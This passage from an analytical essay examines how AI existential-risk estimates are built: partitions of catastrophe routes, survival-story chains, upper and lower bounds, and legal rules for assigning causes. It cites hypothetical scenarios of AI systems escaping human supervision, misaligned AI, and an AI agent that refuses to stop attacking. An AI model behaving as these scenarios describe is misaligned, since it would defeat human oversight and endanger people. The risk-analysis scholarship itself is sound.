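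The division is only valid if every catastrophe in the 17% happens in a future with AGI by 2070. If AGI arrives in 2085 and disaster follows in 2095, that future is in the 17% but does not belong in the 26%. The essay also gives the chance of AGI by 2070 as more than 65%, and a larger divisor would produce a smaller result. Dividing by 80%, for instance, would give about 21%. Both problems suggest that 26% is too high.

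The authors then divided these catastrophes with a tree of four variables:

- Competition is intense if companies or countries try to win at all costs for more than a year, and otherwise mild.
- Takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is fast or slow.
- The world is unipolar if one system gets far enough ahead to dominate and multipolar if several AGI systems exist at once.
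- The AGI is aligned or misaligned, depending on whether it is trying to do what its operator wants.

Four variables with two values each give 16 end points. To find the share of catastrophes at one end point, the authors multiplied the probabilities along its path. For example, they gave intense competition 60%, a fast takeoff given intense competition 50%, a unipolar world given both 60%, and misalignment given all three 70%. The product is 12.6% of all AGI catastrophes. Every path gives each of the four variables one value, so the end points cannot overlap. The order of the variables changes which conditional probabilities the authors have to guess, but not the end points.

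None of the 16 end points is itself a loss of control, so the authors had to make a further estimate at each one. They thought that loss of control would account for only 1% of the catastrophes in a world with mild competition, slow takeoff and a single aligned AGI. With intense competition, fast takeoff and several misaligned systems, they put it at 70%. They then estimated how often humanity would fail to recover. Added up and multiplied by 26%, their figures come to the following, with small discrepancies from rounding:

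| | Loss of control | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The essay also shows that a danger can be present in a catastrophe without being counted as its cause. AGI is misaligned in 64% of the catastrophes in the model, but only 35% of all the catastrophes count as loss of control. So in at least 29% of the catastrophes, AGI is misaligned but the authors attribute the disaster to something else.

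#### Conditional labels on joint probabilities

The essay labels its main results p(existential catastrophe | LoC) = 5.7% and p(existential catastrophe | non-LoC) = 6.0%, where LoC stands for loss of control and the vertical bar means "given". In the table, catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI have a probability of 9.1%, and loss-of-control catastrophes from which humanity never recovers have a probability of 5.7%. This implies that the chance of no recovery given a loss-of-control catastrophe is 5.7 ÷ 9.1, or about 63%, rather than the 5.7% in the label, read literally. For the other catastrophes, it is 6.0 ÷ 16.9, or about 36%.

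The 5.7% is the joint probability, given AGI by 2070, that a catastrophe involves loss of control *and* is unrecoverable. The contest asked for this joint probability, and joint probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can be added. The sum of 11.7% is therefore correct, and only the labels are wrong. But a reader who trusted the labels would think the two kinds of catastrophe are about equally hard to recover from, when in the model loss of control is nearly twice as likely to be permanent.

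#### Changing the rule

The authors know that their two categories can mix. They give the example of a misaligned AGI that seeks power and damages people's ability to find out what is true, which leads to a full-scale nuclear war. They count this as loss of control, so they are using a priority rule that puts loss of control first.

That choice weakens their case for paying attention to other catastrophes. If a quarter of the 5.7% consisted of mixed cases and the authors had counted them under "everything else", the figures would be about 4.3% and 7.4%, with the same total of 11.7%. Their case would also be stronger if they had counted everything that their proposed remedies might prevent. For example, they recommend giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which could also help in the mixed nuclear war.

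Changing the starting figure doesn't affect the comparison either, because it scales both results by the same factor. The conclusion depends more on where the authors draw the line between the categories. They describe the second category in one place as every scenario that is not loss of control, and in another as malicious use or misuse of AI that people still control. The latter description leaves out "value erosion", which the authors include in the category. In value erosion, competition made worse by AGI overwhelms humanity's ability to steer the future, which requires no malicious person and leaves nobody in control.

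The authors count the "production web" as loss of control. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a version in which competition drives automated companies to trade more and more with one another, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. It is hard to see why this counts as loss of control and value erosion does not. If a third of the 6.0% for other catastrophes consisted of similar cases, moving them would give 7.7% for loss of control and 4.0% for everything else. The other catastrophes would still matter, but the two categories would no longer be about equal.

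Some items on the list also don't fit the starting figure. The category of other catastrophes includes stable totalitarianism and a "lame" future that falls far short of what humanity could have achieved. Either could happen without the population falling by 10%, and would then be outside the 26% that the authors divided.

### Independent and mutually exclusive branches

Herrington and eight other participants in AI Safety Camp 2026 built an online tool to let people who disagree about AI compare their assumptions. It uses a different tree, which first separates worlds in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely from those in which it doesn't. The tree then divides the AI-driven worlds by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. If it comes from one, the next division is whether that AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, which a simple missile-detection system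 in charge of nuclear retaliation would not have. If the AI has such a model, the last division is whether it expects the catastrophe or has made a mistake.

The two cases form a partition, so the total probability of catastrophe is found by multiplying the chance of catastrophe in each case by the probability of that case, then adding the results. If a user gives AI-driven worlds a probability of 60%, and thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance in those worlds and a 5% chance in the others, the total is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 14%.

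The project's members describe the branches at each level as both independent and mutually exclusive. Two events that each have some chance of happening cannot be both. If A and B are independent,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

and the product of two numbers above zero is above zero. If A and B are mutually exclusive, P(A and B) is zero. With branches of 60% and 40%, independence would put 24% of all worlds in both branches at once. The members themselves point out that making one branch more likely must make the others less likely, which is a good description of events that are not independent.

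They may mean that the branches are separate, so a user can raise the chance of catastrophe in AI-driven worlds from 20% to 50% without changing the 5% for the other worlds. That is true, and the calculation needs nothing more, because the tool never multiplies the probabilities of two branches as though both could happen. The mistaken wording therefore doesn't affect the total.

For users who enter ranges instead of single numbers, the tool also has an "independent" setting, which runs a Monte Carlo simulation that draws from each range separately. "Independent" has its usual statistical meaning here, but the assumption is doubtful. Someone who is too optimistic about one branch is probably too optimistic about others. Separate draws let such errors cancel out, which would make the range for the total too narrow.

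The terrorists' agent is a harder test for the tree. AI made the catastrophe more likely, and most of the danger came from one system. If that system understood what its actions would lead to and carried on, the case reaches a single end point, so the tree correctly counts it once. But an obedient system that knowingly helps a cult design a pathogen could reach the same end point. The tree has no question about whether anyone misused the system or whether it was misaligned, so a user can't get the separate probabilities of misuse and misalignment from the result.

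The first branching point has a subtler problem. It divides worlds by whether AI raises the overall chance of catastrophe, but even in a world where it does, a catastrophe may have nothing to do with AI. Conversely, AI might greatly reduce the danger of nuclear war while adding a small danger of its own. AI would then make catastrophe less likely overall, and if the small danger did lead to one, a catastrophe caused by AI would fall on the non-AI side of the tree. Herrington admits that the distinction is hard to define precisely and says the team argued about it repeatedly.

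A tree can be a valid partition and still divide the future in ways its users don't care about. Some readers of Herrington's post also complained that it was irrelevant whether the AI had a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI would improve or whether current alignment techniques would work.

### Overlap in two published classifications

Categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be useless. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a deliberately silly example, sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their own tree sorts harm to society from AI by who is accountable for it, because they hope this will help people find new risks and choose policies.

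The first question in their tree is whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. If there is one, the harm is Type 2 ("bigger than expected") when the creators did not expect a major impact on society, Type 3 ("worse than expected") when they expected a major impact but not a substantial risk, and Type 4 ("willful indifference") when they expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm. Intended harm is Type 5 if the creators are criminals and Type 6 if they act for a state.

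Critch and Russell borrow the idea from fault trees, in which the end points cover every possibility if the branches at each step do. They emphasise completeness more than exclusivity, but yes-or-no questions provide both. They describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out, so it is partly a residual category, although it also has its own definition.

The questions are about the people who created the AI, but the examples of Type 5 are about people who changed it later. In one example, somebody adapts a program for flying delivery drones to carry explosives. The program's creators did not intend any harm, so answering the questions rules out Type 5. If they also didn't expect a major impact, the answer is Type 2, where Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. Whoever adapts the program could be considered a creator of the new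 version, but this would settle the matter only if everyone who uses the tree adopts the same reading. Otherwise, one person may count the drone attack under Type 2 and another under Type 5, and adding their estimates would count it twice.

The tree separates misuse from misalignment no better than Herrington's does. The same catastrophe is Type 5 if the terrorists built their uncontrollable agent themselves, and Type 3 if they got it from a company that had expected it to be important and safe.

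The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that these categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". It puts loss of control under malfunctions, but includes cases in which someone designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control, possibly out of malice. Such cases would fit just as well under misuse. The report also splits loss of control between sections. The malfunctions section covers systems that actively escape control, while scenarios similar to gradual over-reliance on AI fall partly under systemic risks.

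This is harmless in a report that describes risks, as long as nobody asks an expert for the probability of a catastrophe under each heading and adds up the answers.

### Risks as parts of one system

Deogin has a more basic objection to dividing up risks. Researchers often treat AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as nearly independent hazards, and Deogin argues that in a closely connected world this misses much of what could go wrong. In one example, a deadly pandemic spreads only because of international trade. Countries respond by reducing transport, and the reduced transport and climate change together cause famines and the collapse of civilization, which neither would have caused alone. Deogin asks which of these is "the direct risk".

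On this view, the hazard is only part of the explanation. Deogin compares it to a peanut, which is dangerous to a person who has an allergy (a vulnerability) and is in the same room (an exposure). How people respond matters too. The hazard is also only part of the explanation on the accumulative path in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where failures spread from one weakened system to the next. Counting the collapse under whatever caused the final shock would be misleading, since a different shock might have caused a similar collapse a year later.

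Outcomes can be partitioned even when their causes interact. In the thousand futures, 40 of the 155 catastrophes are in cells for two or more routes because routes interact. Deogin's famine would go in a cell for pandemics and climate change together, so nobody would have to decide which was the direct risk. The sum is correct as long as each future is in exactly one cell, however strongly the causes affect one another.

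The objection is stronger against priority rules, which do count such a famine under one cause. It also applies to how people estimate the probabilities. A specialist who imagines a pandemic in an otherwise healthy world may never think of the famine, and then its probability is missing from every cell, however the outcomes are divided.

If the world is as connected as Deogin believes, a partition may also become less informative. Suppose each of the 155 catastrophes involved misalignment, misuse and war. All of them would fall into the same cell, leaving the other six empty. The total would still be 15.5%, but the partition would no longer help anyone choose between remedies. Deogin does not reject the study of single hazards but thinks it is insufficient, and suggests finding the points where the whole system could fail and making them more resilient. This can be worthwhile even without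 knowing which hazard will occur.

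## Estimating routes in order, each given that the earlier ones failed

A priority rule assigns each mixed catastrophe to one route, so none is counted twice. An estimator can get the same effect by taking the routes in order. The estimator first estimates the chance of a catastrophe that involves misalignment, then the chance of a misuse catastrophe given that the first kind doesn't happen, and then the chance of a war catastrophe given that neither of the others happens.

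Of the thousand invented futures, 100 have a catastrophe involving misalignment, or 10%. That leaves 900. Misuse plays a part in 60 catastrophes, but 30 of them also involve misalignment and have already gone, so the next figure is 30 out of 900, or 3.33%. That leaves 870 futures, and 25 of these end in a catastrophe from war alone, which is 2.87%. The three percentages are shares of different groups, so the estimator has to multiply each by the size of its group before adding:

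0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0333 + 0.87 × 0.0287 = 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.025 = 15.5%.

The chance of escaping every route gives the same answer. The world escapes misalignment with probability 0.9. If it does, it escapes misuse with probability 0.9667, and if it escapes both, it escapes war with probability 0.9713:

0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.9713 = 84.5%,

which leaves 15.5% for catastrophe. This looks like the independence formula, but it doesn't assume independence, because each number already takes the earlier routes into account. Mathematicians call it the chain rule. It needs one number per route instead of one per combination, and the total is the same in any order, although the order changes each route's share.

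The method fails if the specialists report their usual estimates instead of assuming that the earlier routes failed. With the usual 6% for misuse and 4% for war, the calculation reduces to the independence formula, and the total is 18.8%. Someone can also get the conditional figures right but forget to weight each one by the probability that the earlier routes failed. Adding 10%, 3.33% and 2.87% gives 16.2%, which is still too high, and the error is small here only because the probabilities are small.

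### What the condition includes

The condition "no misalignment catastrophe" includes futures in which researchers solve alignment, those in which nobody builds a powerful system, and those in which a misaligned system exists but never gets an opportunity to do much harm. A misuse specialist who imagines only well-aligned AI leaves out some of the 900 futures.

Avoiding catastrophe by the first route is also evidence that governments and companies are careful. In the earlier example, they are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of two routes has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe if they are careless. Out of 1,000 futures, 500 are careless, and 200 of those have a misalignment catastrophe. That leaves 800 futures, of which 300 are careless and 500 are careful. Misuse leads to catastrophe in 40% of the 300, or 120 futures, which is 15% of the 800. The specialist's figure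 should therefore fall from 20% to 15%, since a world that has avoided the first catastrophe is more likely to be a careful one. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 32%, as before.

People find this kind of adjustment difficult. They have to imagine a world in which something they may have thought likely did not happen, work out what else would probably be different, and then estimate the probability of the next route.

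### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same kind of chain to the ways humanity might survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the authors describe two ways for each to be false:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
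- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes cases where AI systems take political control but leave people free in their private lives. The estimate covers a few thousand years, a much longer period than most estimates cover.

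Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. So the authors multiply the chance of no technical plateau by the chance of no cultural plateau, then by the chances that alignment and oversight fail, each given that the earlier stories failed. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives at the first head and is destroyed if all four land tails.

They work through several imaginary estimators. In this table, each story's percentage is its chance of success given that the stories to its left have failed:

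| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk at or below 5%, that person must believe that alignment or oversight would then succeed at least 75% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues think the challenges facing each story make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable.

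Some of their arithmetic is wrong, though not in ways that affect this conclusion. For an estimator who gives each story between 5% and 25%, they report a risk of 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316; five stories would give 24%. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between the two estimates of the chance of destruction. The two estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ by a factor of about three.

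### Why no routes are added

In this calculation, Cappelen and colleagues estimate how likely each of four protections is to fail, not how likely misuse or misalignment is to destroy humanity. A future in which all four fail therefore counts once, however many routes to disaster it involves. They treat a technical plateau as a protection only if AI is too weak to destroy humanity either by escaping control or as a terrorist group's weapon. In fault tree terms, they combine the failed protections with an AND gate, whereas adding the probabilities of routes is an attempt at an OR gate.

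Ways of surviving can overlap too. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a castaway whom two companies might each send a boat to rescue. If both send boats and the castaway boards the first company's, we could credit the rescue to the first company or to both. They argue that this choice makes no difference to the calculation, because what matters about the second company is whether it would send a boat if the first did not.

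They are right as long as everyone answers that question. If someone enters unconditional figures instead, the result can be badly wrong, and the direction of the error depends on whether the routes are defined as protections or as causes of harm. Suppose both plateaus have failed and alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding. Oversight would also work in 50% of these futures, but in 80% of those where alignment succeeds and only 20% of those where it fails. If alignment fails, oversight therefore has an 80% chance of failing too. With the plateaus at 50% each, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. Entering the overall 50% for oversight gives 6.25%, which is too low. With routes to catastrophe, unconditional figures made the total too high, 18.8% instead of 15.5%. Positive association causes both errors. Their directions differ because one calculation multiplies the chances that protections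 fail and the other combines causes of harm.

Under the narrow definition, a story happens only if the earlier ones have failed. The moderate optimist's stories then have unconditional probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The stories are mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities gives the chance of survival, 93.75%. But treating these probabilities as conditional and multiplying the chances of failure gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.9375 = 30.8%, nearly five times the correct 6.25%.

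Alignment and oversight are probably associated. Cappelen and colleagues write that the challenges to different stories are "structurally independent", but they admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight partly overlap. For example, an AI system in conflict with people over resources is harder to align and to supervise.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that this should change even the moderate optimist's 50%. The best way to supervise powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if some AI is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that depend on alignment and methods that do not, treats them as equally likely, and removes the first kind once alignment has failed. The chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. Also removing a third kind, which depends on a ban on research,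 raises the risk to 10.4%.

The argument applies to someone who chose 50% without thinking about the condition. Cappelen and colleagues' 50% is already supposed to be the chance of oversight after alignment has failed, so anyone who took that seriously would have nothing to correct. Grossi's exact figures are also doubtful. Grossi assumes that successful alignment always provides oversight. If alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance overall, oversight then happens only when alignment succeeds, so the risk would be 12.5%, not 9.375%.

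Grossi points out that how an earlier story fails can affect the chances of later ones. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to cut funding for AI research, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. People would then understand the system less well than if they had never attempted a ban, and oversight would be less likely to work. "No cultural plateau" covers both a world that never tried to ban the research and one that tried and failed, so an estimator has to consider how likely each is before estimating the chance that oversight would work.

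### Dung's two bounds

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, praises this approach but argues that it tends to overestimate the risk. The product is the chance that four particular survival stories all fail. If there is a fifth way to survive, Cappelen and colleagues count some futures in which humanity survives as destruction. The product is therefore an upper bound on the risk.

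Dung's example is a "multipolar" future with many superhuman AI systems that keep getting more powerful without reaching a plateau. Many are misaligned, and some have escaped human supervision. Yet none destroys humanity, because the others might stop any system that tried to take control. Dung compares this to why no one has destroyed humanity so far. Nobody has the ability alone, and large groups who might want to do it find it hard to coordinate.

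Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned a similar case, in which misaligned systems are locked in stable conflict, and called it a limiting case of oversight. Dung finds this a strange use of the word, since nobody is detecting or disabling anything on humanity's behalf. But the argument doesn't depend on the label. Anyone can make a list complete by adding "or humanity survives in some other way", or by stretching the definition of oversight until it covers everything left. The estimate accounts for the multipolar future only if the person who chose the number had that future in mind. Someone who gave oversight 50% while thinking about monitoring and off switches would have to raise that number after widening the definition.

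Dung also argues that no one can sensibly estimate a catch-all story on its own without some idea of what it contains. Grossi shows how much the result depends on that guess. Adding a catch-all with a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.125%. If the catch-all turned out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance given that the earlier ones failed, the risk would be 0.39%, an eighth as much, even though 50% is meant to express ignorance in both cases.

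Dung proposes also estimating a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. Traditional arguments about AI risk, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking systems, describe a way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Dung calls these "destruction stories". The probability of any one of them is a lower bound, because catastrophe could also happen in other ways. An estimator could combine several by adding their probabilities, after making them conditional in the way that Cappelen and colleagues do for survival stories. Omitting a destruction story makes this total too low, and omitting a survival story makes the estimate based on survival stories too high, so the true probability should lie between the two.

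If destruction stories gave a lower bound of 13% and survival stories gave an upper bound of 22%, for instance, the risk would be between 13% and 22%, even if both lists were incomplete. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

### The reply and other commentaries

In a December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their figure is an upper bound, and are happy to add multipolar outcomes as a fifth story. In their version of that story, aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. This version is easier to connect with existing research on using AI to supervise AI, but it is narrower than Dung's example, which works even if every system is misaligned. They are also not sure that many AI systems would be safer than one, because the systems might fight instead of bargaining, and aligned systems might be less capable than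 their rivals.

They doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. People know which reasons matter because they have seen friends miss many parties, but nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI, or fail to, so there is no record to check the list against. An unlisted story can also matter without being very likely. If a multipolar standoff would save humanity in a fifth of the futures where the other four stories fail, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 5%, the level that Cappelen and colleagues call significant.

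Two other commentaries each address one step in the estimate. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the paper gives too little reason to doubt the alignment story. Svarc thinks that conflicting goals and power-seeking do not by themselves show that AI will destroy humanity, just as they do not show that nation states will. If this persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 80%, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%. The original figure would still be an upper bound, but a much less informative one. On the cultural plateau, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that unrest over lost jobs is a more promising route to a ban on frontier AI research than accidents are.

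In another commentary, Vredenburgh raises a problem for the upper bound itself. A technical plateau would not guarantee survival, because a scientific barrier to extremely powerful AI might not prevent an accumulative catastrophe, in which harm builds up slowly. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI capable of causing extinction over hundreds of years would count as powerful enough to rule out a technical plateau, however weak it looked.

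Like the catch-all, this answer corrects the definition without correcting the estimate. Someone who gave the technical plateau 50% while thinking only about obstacles to superintelligence has included futures that don't belong there under the paper's definition. If a tenth of the futures in that 50% end in slow destruction, the true risk is 11.25%, which is 5 percentage points above the moderate optimist's "upper bound" of 6.25%.

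Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that a race to build AI could lead the United States and China into nuclear war, even if neither ever builds extremely powerful systems. Their model leaves this out, so even with perfect estimates, its result is an upper bound on destruction by powerful AI, not on catastrophe by all the usual routes.

### When a sum is a lower bound

The total is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if each conditional probability is weighted by the chance that the earlier routes failed. In the thousand futures, a list with only misalignment and misuse gives 10% + 0.9 × 3.33% = 13%, which is below the true 15.5%. Adding war brings the total to 15.5%. The plain sum of 20% and the unweighted sum of the conditional probabilities, 16.2%, both exceed 15.5%, so neither is a lower bound. Dung presumably intends a weighted sum, but says only that the probabilities are added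 after conditioning.

A plain sum over an incomplete list of routes can be too high or too low, because double counting raises it and missing routes lower it. Suppose gradual loss of control, which the example leaves out, leads to catastrophe in another 30 futures that involve none of the three routes. The true total is then 18.5%, and the plain sum of 20% for the named routes is still too high. If the number is 60 instead of 30, the true total is 21.5%, and the plain sum is too low because the omission is larger than the double counting.

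However much the routes overlap, the total probability of catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of the most likely route. That gives a reliable lower bound only if the estimate for that route is sound. If the misalignment specialist reports 30% when the correct figure is 10%, removing every overlap will not make 30% a lower bound. Listing scenarios only protects an estimator against leaving some out.

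Dung hopes that estimators will make the estimate increasingly precise by considering more and more concrete scenarios. But each new scenario makes the conditional question harder. For the twentieth, the estimator has to imagine a world in which none of the first nineteen happened. Concrete scenarios are also likely to overlap. One might involve an AI agent that criminals release on purpose, and another an agent that escapes and then recruits criminals, but some futures fit both descriptions.

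Dung's test for conflicts can detect double counting only if the upper bound is lower than the plain sum. If survival stories give an upper bound of 18%, a plain sum of 20% contradicts it, but the weighted chain of 15.5% does not. The estimates for the separate routes could all be correct, and the conflict would come entirely from adding them. If the upper bound is 25%, the plain sum falls below it and the test misses the double counting.

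The test also requires both sides to estimate the same event. Cappelen and colleagues' figures cover a few thousand years, while many destruction stories end in 2100. Humanity has more time to be destroyed over the longer period, so comparing the two could hide a real conflict between the estimates. Counting a war over the race to build AI among the destruction stories could also make the estimates seem to conflict when they don't, because the survival stories leave that war out.

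## Assigning one catastrophe to one cause

Ranking the routes gives the correct total probability of catastrophe, but each route's share depends on the ranking. An estimator can instead split each mixed catastrophe equally among the routes that contributed to it. Misalignment then gets the 65 futures that involve no other route, half of the 25 it shares only with misuse, half of the 5 it shares only with war, and a third of the 5 that involve all three, for a total of about 82. The table compares this split with two rankings.

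| How mixed catastrophes count | Misalignment | Misuse | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment first, then misuse | 10% | 3% | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| War first, then misuse | 6.5% | 5% | 4% | 15.5% |
| Equal split | 8.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 15.5% |

The shares in the last row seem to add up to 15.6% only because they are rounded. Misalignment's share looks four times as large as war's if misalignment comes first, but only 1.6 times as large if war comes first.

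Averaging over all six orders gives the same result as the equal split. When a future involves misalignment and misuse, misalignment comes before misuse in half of the orders, so its average share of that future's probability is half. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members.

### Four rules and two hard cases

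Lawyers, doctors and philosophers have long dealt with mixed causes, and they have several rules for naming a single cause. Two of the earlier examples show how much the choice of rule matters. In one, armed forces that had gradually lost command of their AI systems fought a missile war. In the other, the terrorists' AI agent obeyed its first orders to attack and then refused to stop.

| Rule | Missile war | Terrorists' agent |
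|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | War and gradual loss of control | Misuse and misalignment |
| Last cause | War | Misalignment |
| Initiating cause | Gradual loss of control | Misuse |
| Equal split | Half to each | Half to each |

The but-for test counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The test often fails to pick out a single cause. The missile war required both the hostility between the countries and the loss of human command, so both count as causes.

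The result also depends on what counts as the harm. An obedient agent would have attacked the first country in the same way. If that attack alone killed a tenth of humanity, misalignment made the disaster worse but was not a but-for cause of the catastrophe.

It can also be difficult to decide what to imagine in place of the missing cause. Without these terrorists, perhaps nobody would have released the agent, or perhaps another group would have done so a month later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who drowns after somebody destroys a life preserver. If that person had left it alone, the life preserver might have been on deck, or heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway.

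Courts also require a proximate cause, roughly one that is close enough to the harm. Under an old version called the last wrongdoer rule, if several people, acting separately, mortally wounded a victim one after another, only the last counted as the legal cause of death. A similar rule for AI would count the missile war under war, and the terrorists' agent under misalignment, because the agent refused to stop after the terrorists gave their order. The rule would assign very few catastrophes to gradual loss of control, because it often does its damage by leaving people unable to stop something else.

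The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to describe the common-sense idea of a cause that judges rely on. They thought that deliberate human choices and abnormal events stand out as causes. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology to show that both principles have good empirical support.

If deliberate choices take precedence, the terrorists' agent is a case of misuse, the opposite of the last-cause rule's answer. In law, a later act can break the chain between an earlier act and the harm only if the later actor is a responsible agent who acts voluntarily. If an AI system is not a responsible agent, its refusal to stop does not break the chain, and the terrorists remain the cause. So the classification could depend on whether an AI system is a responsible agent, which is disputed.

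What seems abnormal depends on what people are used to. Someone who expects officers to make launch decisions will blame the missile war on automated command, while someone who grew up with automated command may blame the false alarm or the hostility. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a similar example from poultry farming. Birds develop yellow shanks when they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, calls it environmental. Every case requires both causes, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between them.

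Statisticians count each death under one underlying cause, even when several conditions contributed to it. Doctors record the chain of conditions that led to the death on the death certificate and list other contributing conditions separately. The World Health Organization defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the chain or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. If a woman falls, breaks her hip and dies of pneumonia after weeks in bed, the underlying cause is the fall. Because each death is counted only once, the deaths from all causes add up to the total number of deaths.

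A rule like this would count the missile war under gradual loss of control and the terrorists' agent under misuse. But it isn't always clear where a chain of causes starts. The armed forces may have automated because they feared each other, in which case the hostility came first. The agent became misaligned while a company was training it, before the terrorists had heard of it. International coding rules settle many such questions for deaths, but no comparable rules exist for AI catastrophes.

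An equal split requires only a list of the routes that played a part, not the order in which they occurred. However, it treats a minor contribution the same as a major one. If the war made misalignment only slightly more dangerous by damaging trust between governments, it is still assigned half of the catastrophe.

### When one cause would have been enough

The but-for test has a more serious problem when a catastrophe has two sufficient causes. When the cult and the misaligned system release their pathogens in the same week, removing only one of them would not prevent the catastrophe. Neither is therefore a but-for cause, and the catastrophe seems to have no cause.

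The same problem arises in law when two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Courts do not accept that neither fire caused the damage. But in cases of pre-emption, where one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the person who started the first fire is liable. Similarly, if the cult's pathogen kills everyone before the misaligned system acts, misuse is the only cause.

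A popular fix is the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without it. Each of the two joined fires passes because it is a necessary part of its own sufficient set. The late fire fails because its set would have to include a house that was still standing when the fire arrived.

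Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test needs a definition of "sufficient". In one example, Pamela drinks poisoned tea, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, which would make the poisoner a cause. A defender can add the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, but Halpern doubts that this helps, since the poisoning and the drinking were already sufficient without it on the obvious reading of the word.

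In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl start from an explicit model of which events depend on which, then ask whether the outcome would depend on a suspected cause if some other facts were different. In their main example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest. If the fire needs both matches, removing either one prevents it, so each is a cause. If either match is enough, Halpern and Pearl test each one by supposing that the other was not dropped. The fire then depends on the match being tested, so each is again a cause.

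Halpern and Pearl allow only changes that leave the actual causal process intact, which excludes pre-empted causes. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, only Suzy's throw breaks it. But the model has to include whose rock hit the bottle, because if it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. A forecaster could make the same mistake by recording that a future contained a hostile cult, a misaligned system and a deadly pandemic, without asking whose pathogen killed people.

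On this definition, a route causes a catastrophe whenever it plays a part, even if another route would have been enough. That fits the route probabilities of 10%, 6% and 4%. Halpern later changed the definition, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the modified version, in which any facts the analyst holds fixed must keep their actual values. If both matches are burning and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so only the two together are a cause. An analyst who used this version would have to count some catastrophes under pairs of routes.

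#### Degrees of responsibility

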